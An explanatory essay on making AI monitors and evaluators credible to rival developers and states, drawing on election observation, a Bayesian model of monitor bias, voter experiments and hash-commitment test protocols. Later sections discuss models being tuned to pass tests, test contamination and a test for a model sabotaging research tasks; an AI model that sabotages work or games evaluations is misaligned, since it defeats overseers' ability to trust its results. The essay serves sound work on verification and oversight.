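# Making AI Monitors and Evaluators Credible to Parties That Distrust Each Other

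## AI monitors, election observers and the parties that distrust them

AI monitors watch how companies and governments build and run artificial intelligence, and report whether they keep to rules they have accepted. A monitor may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Evaluators have a narrower job. They test an AI model or a developer's practices and report the findings. Reports from either matter only if somebody believes them, which is hard to achieve when the readers are rivals who suspect each other of cheating and the monitor of taking sides. Election observers have faced the same suspicion for decades, and their rules for dealing with it are more developed than those of any similar practice.

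A current case shows the difficulty. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Rival developers would agree on the limits, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Four days later Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and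 offered to work on shared measures.

If OpenAI and Anthropic settled on a number, each would report its own score and neither could check the other's. The scores would not be in the same units, because each company measures on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Engineers at each company might wonder whether the other had measured its strongest model or only its strongest public one. They would also know that the other company could gain by cheating. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, by its own account "at a real competitive cost", and a company that only pretended to pause would have avoided that disadvantage.

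### Two things called AI monitoring

The natural remedy is an outsider who looks at both companies and reports. "AI monitoring" can mean two different sorts of outsider.

In the first sense, people test AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate systems for paying clients. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). They would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

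In the second sense, an AI system does the watching. It might read the logs of other AI systems and flag suspicious conduct for a human to look at, or act as an AI judge, which reads the evidence and gives the verdict itself. This appeals to parties with secrets because a human inspector remembers what he or she has seen. Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification* that computer code can discard everything the job does not require, and that all sides can inspect it beforehand. That argument applies much better to a short program than to a large AI model, whose behaviour nobody can determine by reading its code.

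The two kinds of monitor share most of their problems. Both see only what the developer lets them see, and both ask the audience, the party that must decide whether to believe the report, to accept a conclusion drawn from evidence it has not seen. Either may be biased towards the people who chose and paid the organisation's staff or trained the AI judge. A developer that learns either monitor's tests in advance can prepare for them and pass while defeating their purpose. A distrustful audience therefore wants to know whether a monitor can catch a violation and whether it is unbiased enough to report one.

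### Who distrusts whom

Developers distrust other developers. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it was unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant or what oversight would involve. One idea under discussion was the embedded evaluator, an outsider working inside a developer.

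Agreeing on an evaluator proved harder. Anthropic pointed to METR, but industry sceptics answered that the financial and personal ties between the two made METR a non-starter for competitors, according to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR replied that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Neither Olson nor Curi described an error in METR's findings, but competitors can refuse an evaluator over such ties without proving bias.

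Musk suggested having American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead of using a neutral party. Some observers thought that unlikely because the competition is so fierce. But elections use a version of this approach, with candidates and parties sending their own agents to watch the voting and the count.

The public and its officials distrust the developers as a group. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a failure to do so would show "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation to a company's advantage. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere, but added that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". A monitor can do little about this sort of distrust by vouching for a developer's good intentions, because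 Baker already accepts them. Henry Papadatos, who directs the organisation SaferAI, similarly complained that the developers' disclosures depend on goodwill that the companies can withdraw.

States also distrust each other, and between them the stakes are higher and the facts scarcer. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown needed for safety, so a deal with China is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, much depends on verification, which means checking, in a way the other parties accept,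 that a party keeps an agreed rule.

Harack compared the task to arms control and said it is hard because states and companies both restrict the information that would prove their good conduct. States fear that an inspector will discover weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear revealing the insights that keep them ahead. Preparations are at an early stage. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

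The same report may have to satisfy all three audiences, and what reassures one can alarm another. An evaluator inside the US government might calm American voters, but it would not reassure officials in Beijing, and it might worry a developer that expects its rivals to have more influence in Washington.

### How election observation works

An election observation mission is an organised, temporary group that assesses an election and reports on it publicly without running any part of it. International missions need an invitation from the body that runs the election or from the foreign ministry, early enough for observers to see what happens before polling day, according to the ACE Project's *Election Observation*, part of an online reference work on elections. More than 100 national elections take place each year. Missions usually avoid established democracies, where they would add little,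 and clearly authoritarian states, where their presence might make a sham election look legitimate.

The ACE Project's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* sets out the code that observer missions share. Before a mission goes, the host country must guarantee access to every stage of the election, free movement around the country and freedom to publish the findings. It must also not interfere in the choice of observers. The mission should also seek acceptance from all the major political competitors, and may insist on it. That rule matters because the government that invites the mission often has its own party on the ballot.

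Long-term observers cover the periods before and after the vote. They look at things such as voter registration, how district boundaries are drawn and how complaints are handled, and they talk to officials, journalists and candidates, including those the authorities have disqualified. Election-day observers travel between polling stations and spend about 30 minutes in each. The code warns missions against giving election day too much weight, since a government can tilt an election months earlier.

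Citizen observers monitor elections in their own country. They need accreditation but no diplomatic invitation, because they act under their right to take part in public affairs. They also far outnumber international observers, and over four million people in more than 100 countries have served as citizen observers. Each typically stays in one polling station from opening through the count. This allows a parallel vote tabulation, an independent estimate of the result based on the counts at a random sample of polling stations.

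A mission announces its mandate, membership and length of stay when it arrives. It publishes a preliminary statement after the vote and a final report, usually with recommendations, once the whole process is over. It cannot annul a result, order a recount or punish anyone. The code bases this limit on sovereignty. The people of the country "ultimately determine credibility and legitimacy", and foreign guests must obey local law and must not obstruct the process. The limit is probably practical too, since few governments would invite a body that could overturn their election. Observers can criticise in public, withdraw or decline to come, but any other influence they have depends on whether people believe them.

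AI evaluators, too, can usually do little more than report the violations they find. The White House's framework for AI developers is voluntary, and so is the incident-reporting scheme that OpenAI proposed in September 2026.

### Where the Declaration came from

Handbooks for observers had existed since at least 1984, but after contentious elections in Zimbabwe and elsewhere in the early 2000s, the leading groups decided that they had to be clearer about their aims and methods. The first informal talks on the code, between the National Democratic Institute, an American nonprofit, and the UN's electoral assistance office, took place in 2001, according to International IDEA's *The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*. In October 2003 the Carter Center, founded by the former US president Jimmy Carter, brought 15 organisations together in Atlanta. A meeting in Johannesburg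 in 2004 added citizen observers and African election officials, and a meeting in Brussels settled the final details.

On 27 October 2005, a group of organisations endorsed the text at the United Nations in New York and agreed that it would not be legally binding. The ACE Project counts 22 original endorsers, while UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025) gives 21. The text differed from the earlier handbooks in that its endorsers met every year from 2006 to check how they were putting it into practice. The press statement puts the number of endorsers at 54 by December 2025, while the ACE Project and International IDEA both give a current total of 55.

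### Where the comparison is weak

AI development lacks close equivalents to three features of elections: a date known in advance, public rules, and a result that people can check by recounting paper ballots.

AI monitoring has to be continuous, whereas an election observation mission can concentrate its people on one day. A developer can start a training run at any time and can go on improving a model after the main run has ended, so a monitor who visits twice a year might miss the day on which the developer passed the limit. AI monitors also have fewer rules to apply. Observers judge an election against national law and international commitments, but the developers who discussed limits in late 2026 had not yet chosen any.

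Measurement is harder still. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan stressed that perplexity does not measure the effects of that stage at all. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much this matters, using models whose internal parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading private models, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Both companies' models could then become much more capable while a monitor truthfully reported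 that the companies had kept to the agreed number.

AI monitoring differs from election observation most in its secrecy. Election observers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements about voting technology, but a developer is unlikely to admit anyone to its training systems without one. Even publishing one curve of perplexity scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", wrote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Evaluators can generally question a model and read its answers, but can't see its training data or internal parameters. The election comparison is therefore a better guide to how a monitor should behave (whom it consults, what it publishes and when) than to how it can establish the facts.

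### Hash commitments

Cryptography offers a partial way round the secrecy. A cryptographic commitment, in Harack's description, identifies data securely without revealing any of it. The simplest kind is the hash commitment. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, a sort of fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and a change of one character gives a completely different one. A good hash function also leaves no practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to construct a second file that matches it. These are the opening characters that SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces for two sentences that differ only in the final full stop:

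```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog     ->  d7a8fbb307d78094...
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.    ->  ef537f25c895bfa7...
```

Suppose an evaluator writes its test questions in March and publishes only their fingerprint, which reveals nothing that would help the developer prepare. In June, after the test, the evaluator releases the questions, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches the published one, the evaluator did not swap the questions after seeing the answers. A developer can likewise publish fingerprints of its training records now and show the records to an inspector later. In Harack's proposal for rival states, the hardware produces commitments of this kind while it computes, and a data centre guarded by both sides later uses them to check that the state under inspection has handed over the true data.

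A rival can identify an easily guessed file from its fingerprint. If an evaluator commits to a verdict that can only be "passed" or "failed", for example, the rival can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random string to the file before hashing it and reveals the string along with the verdict. Neither the fingerprint nor the random string helps detect a file that was false from the start. A developer that kept two sets of training records could commit to the doctored set, and the fingerprint would still match.

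## When a distrustful audience believes a monitor

A hash commitment can prove that an evaluator did not swap its test questions, but a rival developer still has to decide whether to believe the evaluator's result. A short model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how the developer's opinions of the evaluator's skill and bias combine in that decision.

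### A model of belief

Suppose a monitor checks whether a developer is keeping to an agreed limit, then reports either "clean" or "violation". Three numbers describe the audience's opinion of the monitor. The detection rate, d, is the chance that an honest monitor reports a violation when one has happened. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that an honest monitor reports a violation when none has happened. The third number, b, is the chance that the monitor is dishonest and would report "clean" whatever it found.

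Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. An audience that thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer complied has odds of 4 to 1. When a report arrives, the audience multiplies these odds by the probability of getting that report from a compliant developer, divided by the probability of getting it from a cheating one. A clean report can come from a monitor that always says "clean" or from an honest monitor that raised no alarm, so the multiplier is:

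```
b + (1 - b)(1 - f)
------------------
b + (1 - b)(1 - d)
```

With an illustrative detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a clean report has these effects:

| Chance that the monitor always says "clean" (b) | Multiplier on the odds of compliance | New belief in compliance, starting from 50% | New belief in compliance, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 90% | 70% |
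| 0.3 | 2.6 | 72% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |

Better detection does little to repair this damage. The multiplier can never exceed 1/b, however good the monitor's instruments are, so an audience that thinks the monitor has an even chance of being a stooge will at most double the odds it assigns to compliance. An unbiased monitor that catches only half of all violations has a multiplier of 1.9, slightly higher than the 1.8 of a monitor that catches nine in ten but has a b of 0.5.

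Repeat visits by the same monitor also help less than visits by separate monitors. With b at 0.3, two clean reports from one monitor multiply the odds by 3.0, because a stooge would say "clean" both times. Two clean reports from separate monitors, each with a b of 0.3 and no shared loyalties or errors, multiply the odds by 6.8.

Clean reports also make the monitor look worse. If an audience starts with a b of 0.3 and thinks the developer is equally likely to have complied or cheated, one clean report raises its estimate of the chance that the monitor is a stooge from 30% to 45%. If the audience was instead 80% sure that the developer was cheating, its estimate rises to 61%. A monitor that keeps clearing a widely distrusted developer can therefore lose credibility even if it makes no mistakes.

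### Reports against a friend

An adverse report, by contrast, is equally strong evidence whether b is 0 or 0.9. Only an honest monitor reports a violation in this model, so the probability of an adverse report is (1 - b)d if the developer cheated and (1 - b)f if it complied. The (1 - b) cancels, so the report multiplies the odds of a violation by d/f, which is 18 here. An audience that started at 50% now puts the probability of compliance at about 5%.

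The reverse holds for a monitor that the audience suspects of hostility. If the audience sees a 0.3 chance that the monitor would report a violation whatever it found, an accusation multiplies the odds of a violation by only 2.8, while a clean report still divides them by 9.5, as it would without the suspicion.

This is why a monitor's finding against its own friends is persuasive. Most supposedly neutral monitors face some suspicion of bias both for and against the developer, but nobody suspects the developer's friend of inventing a charge against it. A friend may also accuse the developer only on strong evidence. Suppose this caution cuts the detection rate to 0.6 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01. The friend misses more violations, but each accusation now multiplies the odds of a violation by 60.

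On this reasoning, the ties between METR and Anthropic that industry sceptics complained about should make METR's favourable findings on Anthropic less credible, but not its unfavourable ones.

These results assume that a biased monitor never reports a violation by a developer it favours, but a real one might do so now and then to look independent. If b is 0.5 and a biased monitor reports a violation at random one time in ten, the force of an adverse report drops from 18 to 6.7. The model also assumes that b is the same for honest and cheating developers, which is doubtful when developers choose their own monitors. If the audience thinks that 10% of compliant developers and 50% of cheating ones would hire a biased monitor, a clean report multiplies the odds by only 1.7, compared with 2.6 when the figure is 30% for both.

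### Biased advisers and biased mediators

Political scientists made versions of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, concluded that a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice can reasonably consult an adviser who shares their leanings. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

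Advice has value only if it can change a decision. Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that a developer complied, and will act only if its confidence falls below 50%. An accusation from the neutral monitor, with its force of 18, would lower that confidence to 51%, so the regulator would do nothing whatever the monitor reported. An accusation from the cautious friend would lower it to 24%, and the regulator would act.

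Calvert's advisers lean towards one option with a certain probability, and the decision maker knows which option. They do not act strategically. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) makes the adviser a strategic actor who lies when it is in their interest, and studies mediators in conflicts between states. Mediators do a different job from monitors, but both ask one party to accept a statement about another that it cannot check.

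In Kydd's model, one side is content with the status quo but does not know whether its opponent is willing to fight. A mediator with imperfect information about the opponent's willingness speaks to that side, which then decides how much to concede. Larger concessions make war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace will say the opponent is willing to fight even when she believes otherwise. The listener knows this and ignores her. A mediator who shares some of the listener's interests would not want it to concede needlessly, so she would tell it if she thought the opponent was bluffing. The listener can therefore believe her when she warns that the opponent will fight. Sharing the listener's interests helps only up to a point, because a mediator who hates concessions even more than the listener does would have a reason to hide a real danger.

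Kydd illustrated this with two warnings. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side, and Milosevic gave way. Two cases cannot establish the theory, and Kydd cited a dissenting account, which held that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and that the invasion threat mattered little.

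Kydd's result requires that the mediator lose nothing by talking, that the listener know her preferences, and that she speak only once, so a lie can't hurt her credibility later. Most important, she must lose something if the negotiations fail. A mediator with no stake in the outcome could be believable, because she would have no reason to lie.

AI evaluators may well have such a stake. An evaluator that favours no developer but badly wants an agreement to survive has a reason to report everyone clean, so its b would not be zero. If an inspector from OpenAI cleared Anthropic, OpenAI would find that more convincing than the same report from a neutral evaluator, because the inspector is on OpenAI's side, as Kydd requires, and is reporting against their own bias, as in Calvert. This gives some support to Musk's suggestion that rivals review each other's models, at least for clean reports. Outsiders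 would give much less weight to accusations by a rival's inspector, and clean reports would also lose their value if the rivals had agreed to overlook each other's violations.

### Which observers Tunisians believed

Some of these ideas have counterparts in experiments on voters. *Who's There?* (Bush and Prather, 2018) studied Tunisia's presidential runoff of 21 December 2014, in which Beji Caid Essebsi beat Moncef Marzouki. In the two weeks after the vote, local interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,107 adults face to face. They rolled dice to assign each person to one of six groups. The control group heard nothing about observers. Each of the other five groups heard that observers from a different source had monitored the election at the government's invitation: American organisations, the European Union, the Arab League, the African Union or Tunisian organisations.

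All five had in fact observed the election and endorsed it, but the interviewers mentioned only the observers' presence and plans, not their verdict. Bush and Prather expected presence alone to matter because a government that means to cheat has less reason to invite competent observers, and because observers make cheating harder. Neither reason applies if people think the observers are incompetent or biased.

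Interviewers then asked respondents whether they trusted the results and whether the results reflected the will of the people. In the control group, 75% said yes to both. On average, hearing about observers made no difference. The table converts Bush and Prather's regression estimates into odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means higher odds than in the comparison group.

| Observers | Odds of a higher credibility rating (control group = 1) | Odds that people called the observers capable (American = 1) | Odds that people called them biased (American = 1) |
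|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | 1.65 | 2.10 | 0.59 |
| European Union | 0.98 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Tunisian | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| American | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| African Union | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Only the Arab League raised people's ratings of the election's credibility. The evidence that it raised them relative to the control group is fairly weak (p = 0.069), but the evidence that it did more than the African Union (p = 0.004) and the Americans (p = 0.019) is stronger. The League's effect was also small compared with that of supporting the winner, Essebsi, which multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about ten. It came mostly from people who had not supported Essebsi, since his voters were already almost certain that the election was credible.

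For the African Union's observers, seeming neutral without seeming competent was not enough. Tunisians thought they were the least biased of all the observers but not especially capable, and hearing about them did not make the election more credible.

To test whether perceptions explained the League's advantage, Bush and Prather gave the observers one point if a person thought them capable and another if the person thought them unbiased. Hearing about the League rather than one of the other four groups raised this score by 0.14 points, and each point was associated with a credibility rating 0.34 higher on a scale from 0 to 2. The League's overall advantage in credibility was 0.12. The score accounted for about 0.05 of this (95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.09), and the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

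This part of the study is correlational, because the researchers randomised the observers' identity but not people's opinions of them. The interviewers also asked about the observers after asking about the election, so some people may have rated the observers highly because they already thought the election was clean.

### Quality and perceived quality

Researchers left the Arab League off their lists of high-quality observers. Its missions had small teams, used improvised methods and stayed only a few days. Bush and Prather suggested that Tunisians saw other strengths in the League. Its observers shared their language, religion and colonial history, and it had rich members. Its members also disagreed about Tunisian politics. Saudi Arabia supported secularists in the region, Qatar supported Islamists, and Kuwait and Oman stayed out of it. Tunisians widely thought that the United States and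 the European Union favoured secular or pro-Western parties.

The survey had no question about why people thought a group capable, so this explanation is partly guesswork. But popularity is a poor alternative explanation. Only 63% of Tunisians in the study viewed Arab states favourably, compared with 80% for the European Union, and in a separate 2013 survey only 19% had confidence in the Arab League.

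In the Bayesian model, d, f and b are the audience's own estimates, so the audience's response depends on the monitor's perceived quality rather than its actual quality. If people believe that a monitor catches 90% of violations when it really catches 30%, they will multiply their odds by 9.5 when the evidence justifies only about 1.4. A cheat can exploit this false reassurance by inviting a low-quality observer group that the public likes. Conversely, an excellent evaluator whose audience thinks it biased will persuade few people, and better tests alone would not solve that problem.

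### Praise and criticism

The Tunisian runoff experiment left out what observers concluded. Bush and Prather had tested the effect of those conclusions two months earlier, after the parliamentary election of October 2014, which the secular party Nidaa Tounes won and the Islamist party Ennahda lost. *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (Bush and Prather, 2017) describes that study, in which interviewers read out either praise or criticism taken from real observer reports. The praise was for a strong legal framework and clean campaigns, and the criticism was about campaign money and alleged vote buying. According to Agnihotri, in *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility*, 353 people heard the praise, 409 heard the criticism and 218 heard neither.

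On a credibility scale from 1 to 4, people who heard praise scored 0.1 points higher than those who heard criticism (p = 0.08). Neither group differed significantly from the people who heard nothing. Among Ennahda's voters, however, criticism lowered the rating by 0.38 points, while praise did not raise it. Whether the observers were American or Tunisian made no significant difference.

The Bayesian model predicts some of this. If people suspect the observers of being lenient toward the government, the observers' praise should have little effect on beliefs and their criticism should have a large one. The model also allows for winners who hardly change their minds, because people who are nearly certain that an election was fair stay fairly confident even after a damaging report. But the results also fit motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence when it suits their side, so losers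 would welcome criticism of an election and winners would dismiss it. Bush and Prather could not separate the two explanations because they had not measured what people believed beforehand.

Bush and Prather later ran similar experiments in the United States and Georgia. *Roundtable Review 16-30* (Weeks, Daxecker and colleagues, 2025) reported that criticism also lowered trust among the losing side in the American elections of 2016 and 2020, but did not change trust among the winning side. *Intervener Identity* (Bush and Prather, 2022) found that capable and unbiased monitors raised credibility in the United States and Tunisia, but in Georgia only among people who were unsure about the election.

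In Georgia, praise from observers reduced trust, which the simple model cannot explain. Such a backfire can be rational. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes the reverse case, in which a rational voter thinks better of a favoured candidate after hearing something bad about them.

None of these studies tested whether praise persuades people most when it comes from capable observers who seem biased against endorsing the election. Bush and Prather suspected that it would, and the model implies the same about a clean report from a hostile monitor.

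### Signatures from rival parties

In an earlier experiment in Kosovo, Dawn Brancati gave people flyers about European observers at a municipal election. Bush and Prather described the result in one article as a positive link between the information and belief that the election was fair, and in the other as "mixed support" for the idea that observers' presence changes minds. The experiment included only one source of observers, so it could not show whether their identity mattered.

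Mbozi (2024), in *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, compared observers with party agents and election officials. In a 2022 online survey, 140 Malawians and 250 Kenyans each saw three pairs of simplified tally sheets, the forms on which polling stations record their counts, and chose the sheet they thought more reliable in each pair. The sheets varied at random in whether an official, an observer and an agent of each main party had signed them, and in whether someone had crossed out and corrected the count.

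A signature from any of these people made a sheet 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to win. Signatures from both parties' agents added 34 points compared with a sheet that no agent had signed. In follow-up questions, respondents rated a sheet signed only by the two rival agents about as highly as one signed by an official, one agent and an observer, so they were not just counting signatures.

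The effect of the two agents' signatures fits the argument about rivals. An agent has little reason to sign a count that cheats their own party, so each signature helps rule out fraud against the signer's party. But Mbozi also found that people preferred sheets with an official's signature even when they had little trust in the election authority. This is harder to reconcile with a model in which distrust destroys a clean report's value. The respondents may have seen the official's signature as a basic requirement. They were also more educated than the general population, and Mbozi had told them that a signature was a useful sign that the signer had been involved in the count.

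### From voters to officials and developers

All of these experiments asked ordinary citizens about elections. Government officials and AI developers are different audiences, and Bush and Prather noted that elites may judge observers differently from the public. Most Tunisians knew little about observer missions and probably judged the missions by the countries behind them. A developer, by contrast, can hire people to study an evaluator's methods, and a state can use its intelligence services to check the evaluator's claims.

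Officials may also need much more certainty than survey respondents, who lose nothing by trusting a bad monitor. A government could lose a great deal if it slows its AI programme because it wrongly believes that a rival has slowed too. If it starts at 50% and insists on being 95% sure, it needs a multiplier of 19, but even the wholly unbiased monitor in the table has only 9.5.

Another difficulty is that officials and companies have reasons to misstate their beliefs. A developer might privately accept an evaluator's findings but still call the evaluator biased, because a dispute would delay an inspection. Surveys of voters provide little evidence about such objections. They also leave out the politicians who pass on a monitor's findings, even though, as Weeks and colleagues pointed out, opposition parties may shape how citizens interpret observers' criticism.

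The evidence from Tunisia, Kosovo, Malawi and Kenya therefore applies to AI monitors only by analogy. Researchers could run a comparable experiment on AI by giving officials and engineers the same evaluation report, attributing it at random to METR, a government institute, a rival developer or an AI judge, and asking whether they would act on it. As in the Tunisian study, they should ask separately about capability and bias, since people might trust an AI judge to be impartial but doubt that it can recognise a violation.

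## Publishing the method before the verdict

People who do not know how a monitor works can only guess how often it would catch a violation. Election observers therefore describe their methods before anyone votes. The Declaration of Principles, a code that observer missions share, commits the organisations that endorse it to judge elections against stated standards and to be "transparent about the principles and observation methodologies they employ" (text reproduced by the ACE Project).

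Under the code, a mission must be large enough and stay long enough to judge the whole election, or else comment only on the parts it watched. A specialised mission that looks only at voter registration, for example, must announce that it draws no conclusions about the election overall. Endorsers may depart from the code in a particular country, but they must explain the departure publicly and answer other endorsers' questions. This makes it harder for a mission to switch methods quietly after seeing results it dislikes.

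### What a mission discloses

Patrick Merloe, one of the negotiators, testified that the drafters took as a leading example the methods of ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) (*Statement of Patrick Merloe*, 2006). ODIHR publishes its methods in the *Election Observation Handbook* (2010), which includes a specimen of the form that observers fill in. A government therefore knows months ahead that observers will check whether the ballot boxes are sealed, whether anyone is pressuring voters to choose a candidate, and whether the number of ballots matches the number of signatures on the voter list.

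On election day, observers work in pairs drawn from different countries. Each pair visits about ten polling stations and fills in one form per visit, so they have to agree on what they saw. They must record whether they witnessed an irregularity themselves or only heard about it. At the end of the form, they rate the polling station on a four-point scale from "very good" to "very bad". A statistician compares the rating with the other answers, so a pair that reported ballot-box stuffing but chose "good" would stand out.

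Election observation missions vary widely in size. ACE Project's *The Structure of International Election Observation Missions* puts the number of observers needed for sufficient coverage at 10 to 50 for EISA, an African electoral institute, and at more than 100 for ODIHR and the European Union. A reader who knows a mission's size can give "we saw no serious problems" more weight when it comes from hundreds of observers than from twenty.

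ODIHR usually publishes its preliminary statement on the afternoon after the vote, when officials may still be counting and nobody has ruled on the complaints. The statement covers the law, the campaign and the media as well as election day, and gives enough evidence to support each conclusion. If a dispute drags on, the mission can leave some staff in the country and issue interim reports.

OSCE/ODIHR also discloses where its evidence is weak. The mission collects enough forms on voting to produce nationwide statistics, but each pair of observers watches only one count, so the data on counting show only general trends. This gap matters because, in ODIHR's experience, fraud is more likely during counting and tabulation than during voting.

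### What a mission hides

ODIHR does not publish in advance its plan for assigning observers to areas and polling stations. It considers some unexpected visits necessary for observation to work. In principle, observers should also randomly choose the polling station where they watch the count.

Keeping the list of polling stations secret makes fraud much harder to hide. Suppose a party stuffs the ballot boxes at 5% of stations and a mission visits 100 stations at random. The chance that the mission misses every affected station is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the party has the list in advance, it can stuff boxes elsewhere, and the chance rises to 100%. Publishing the observers' form does no comparable damage, because a party that knows the questions but not the locations has to behave well everywhere to avoid being caught.

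The general rule is to publish the procedure but keep the sample secret. ODIHR follows it imperfectly. Its observers choose which polling stations to visit within their area, so their sample is not strictly random, and a pair of observers might favour stations near a good road. They also wear identification and introduce themselves on arrival, so officials who did not expect them can still stop cheating during the visit.

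### Commit and reveal

The questions in a test of an AI model correspond to the polling stations. An evaluator can publish everything about the test except the questions, and use a hash commitment to prove later that it did not change them. Suppose a developer claims that its model sabotages fewer than 1% of the research tasks it receives. The test could run as follows.

1. The evaluator publishes the claim, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the threshold for failure. Here it promises 300 runs and will report a failure if it sees a single act of sabotage. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks would get through 300 runs cleanly only 4.9% of the time.
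2. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the file that holds the model's parameters, so that it cannot substitute a tamer model.
3. The evaluator writes 300 test scenarios, adds a long random string to each, and publishes the 300 fingerprints.
4. The evaluator runs the test on the model whose fingerprint the developer published.
5. The evaluator releases the scenarios, the random strings and the model's answers.
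6. Anyone who wants to check recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the published ones and scores the answers again.

For the first step, the evaluator can draw on developers' safety frameworks, which already specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The evaluator should also describe the software around the model, such as its tools and memory. OpenAI pointed out in its guidance on outside evaluations that this software can change a model's performance, and asked for reports to state which claim the test was meant to examine.

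Fixing the questions early also makes it harder for an evaluator to choose among results. Otherwise, an evaluator that wanted to help the developer could write twenty sets of 300 scenarios, run them all and publish only the most favourable. A model with a 1% sabotage rate would then pass 63% of the time instead of 4.9%. The evaluator could still publish fingerprints for all twenty sets and open only one, so the audience needs a single public register of commitments and should treat an unopened commitment as a failed test.

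Commitments do not stop an evaluator from leaking the questions to the developer, or the developer from reading them during the test, which is easy if the model runs on the developer's computers. Sealed hardware might prevent the developer from reading them during the test. Without it, the evaluator should assume that the developer has seen every scenario used so far.

### Why openness costs more with AI

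A list of the polling stations that election observers visited last year won't help a cheat much if the observers draw a new sample this year. Test questions for AI are harder to replace because experts have to write them. Publishing them can ruin them, since developers train models on text from the internet and a later model may already have seen the questions and answers. OpenAI's guidance lists this problem, known as contamination, among the threats to a valid result, according to tokenfeed's *openai publishes the rules for grading the thing that grades itself*.

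Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, a criticism the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made of Anthropic's Claude 4. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes most of its tests, the released model is certain to pass, whether or not it is safe. Its good behaviour could still break down as soon as someone tries to get round it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

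Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic is instead giving METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

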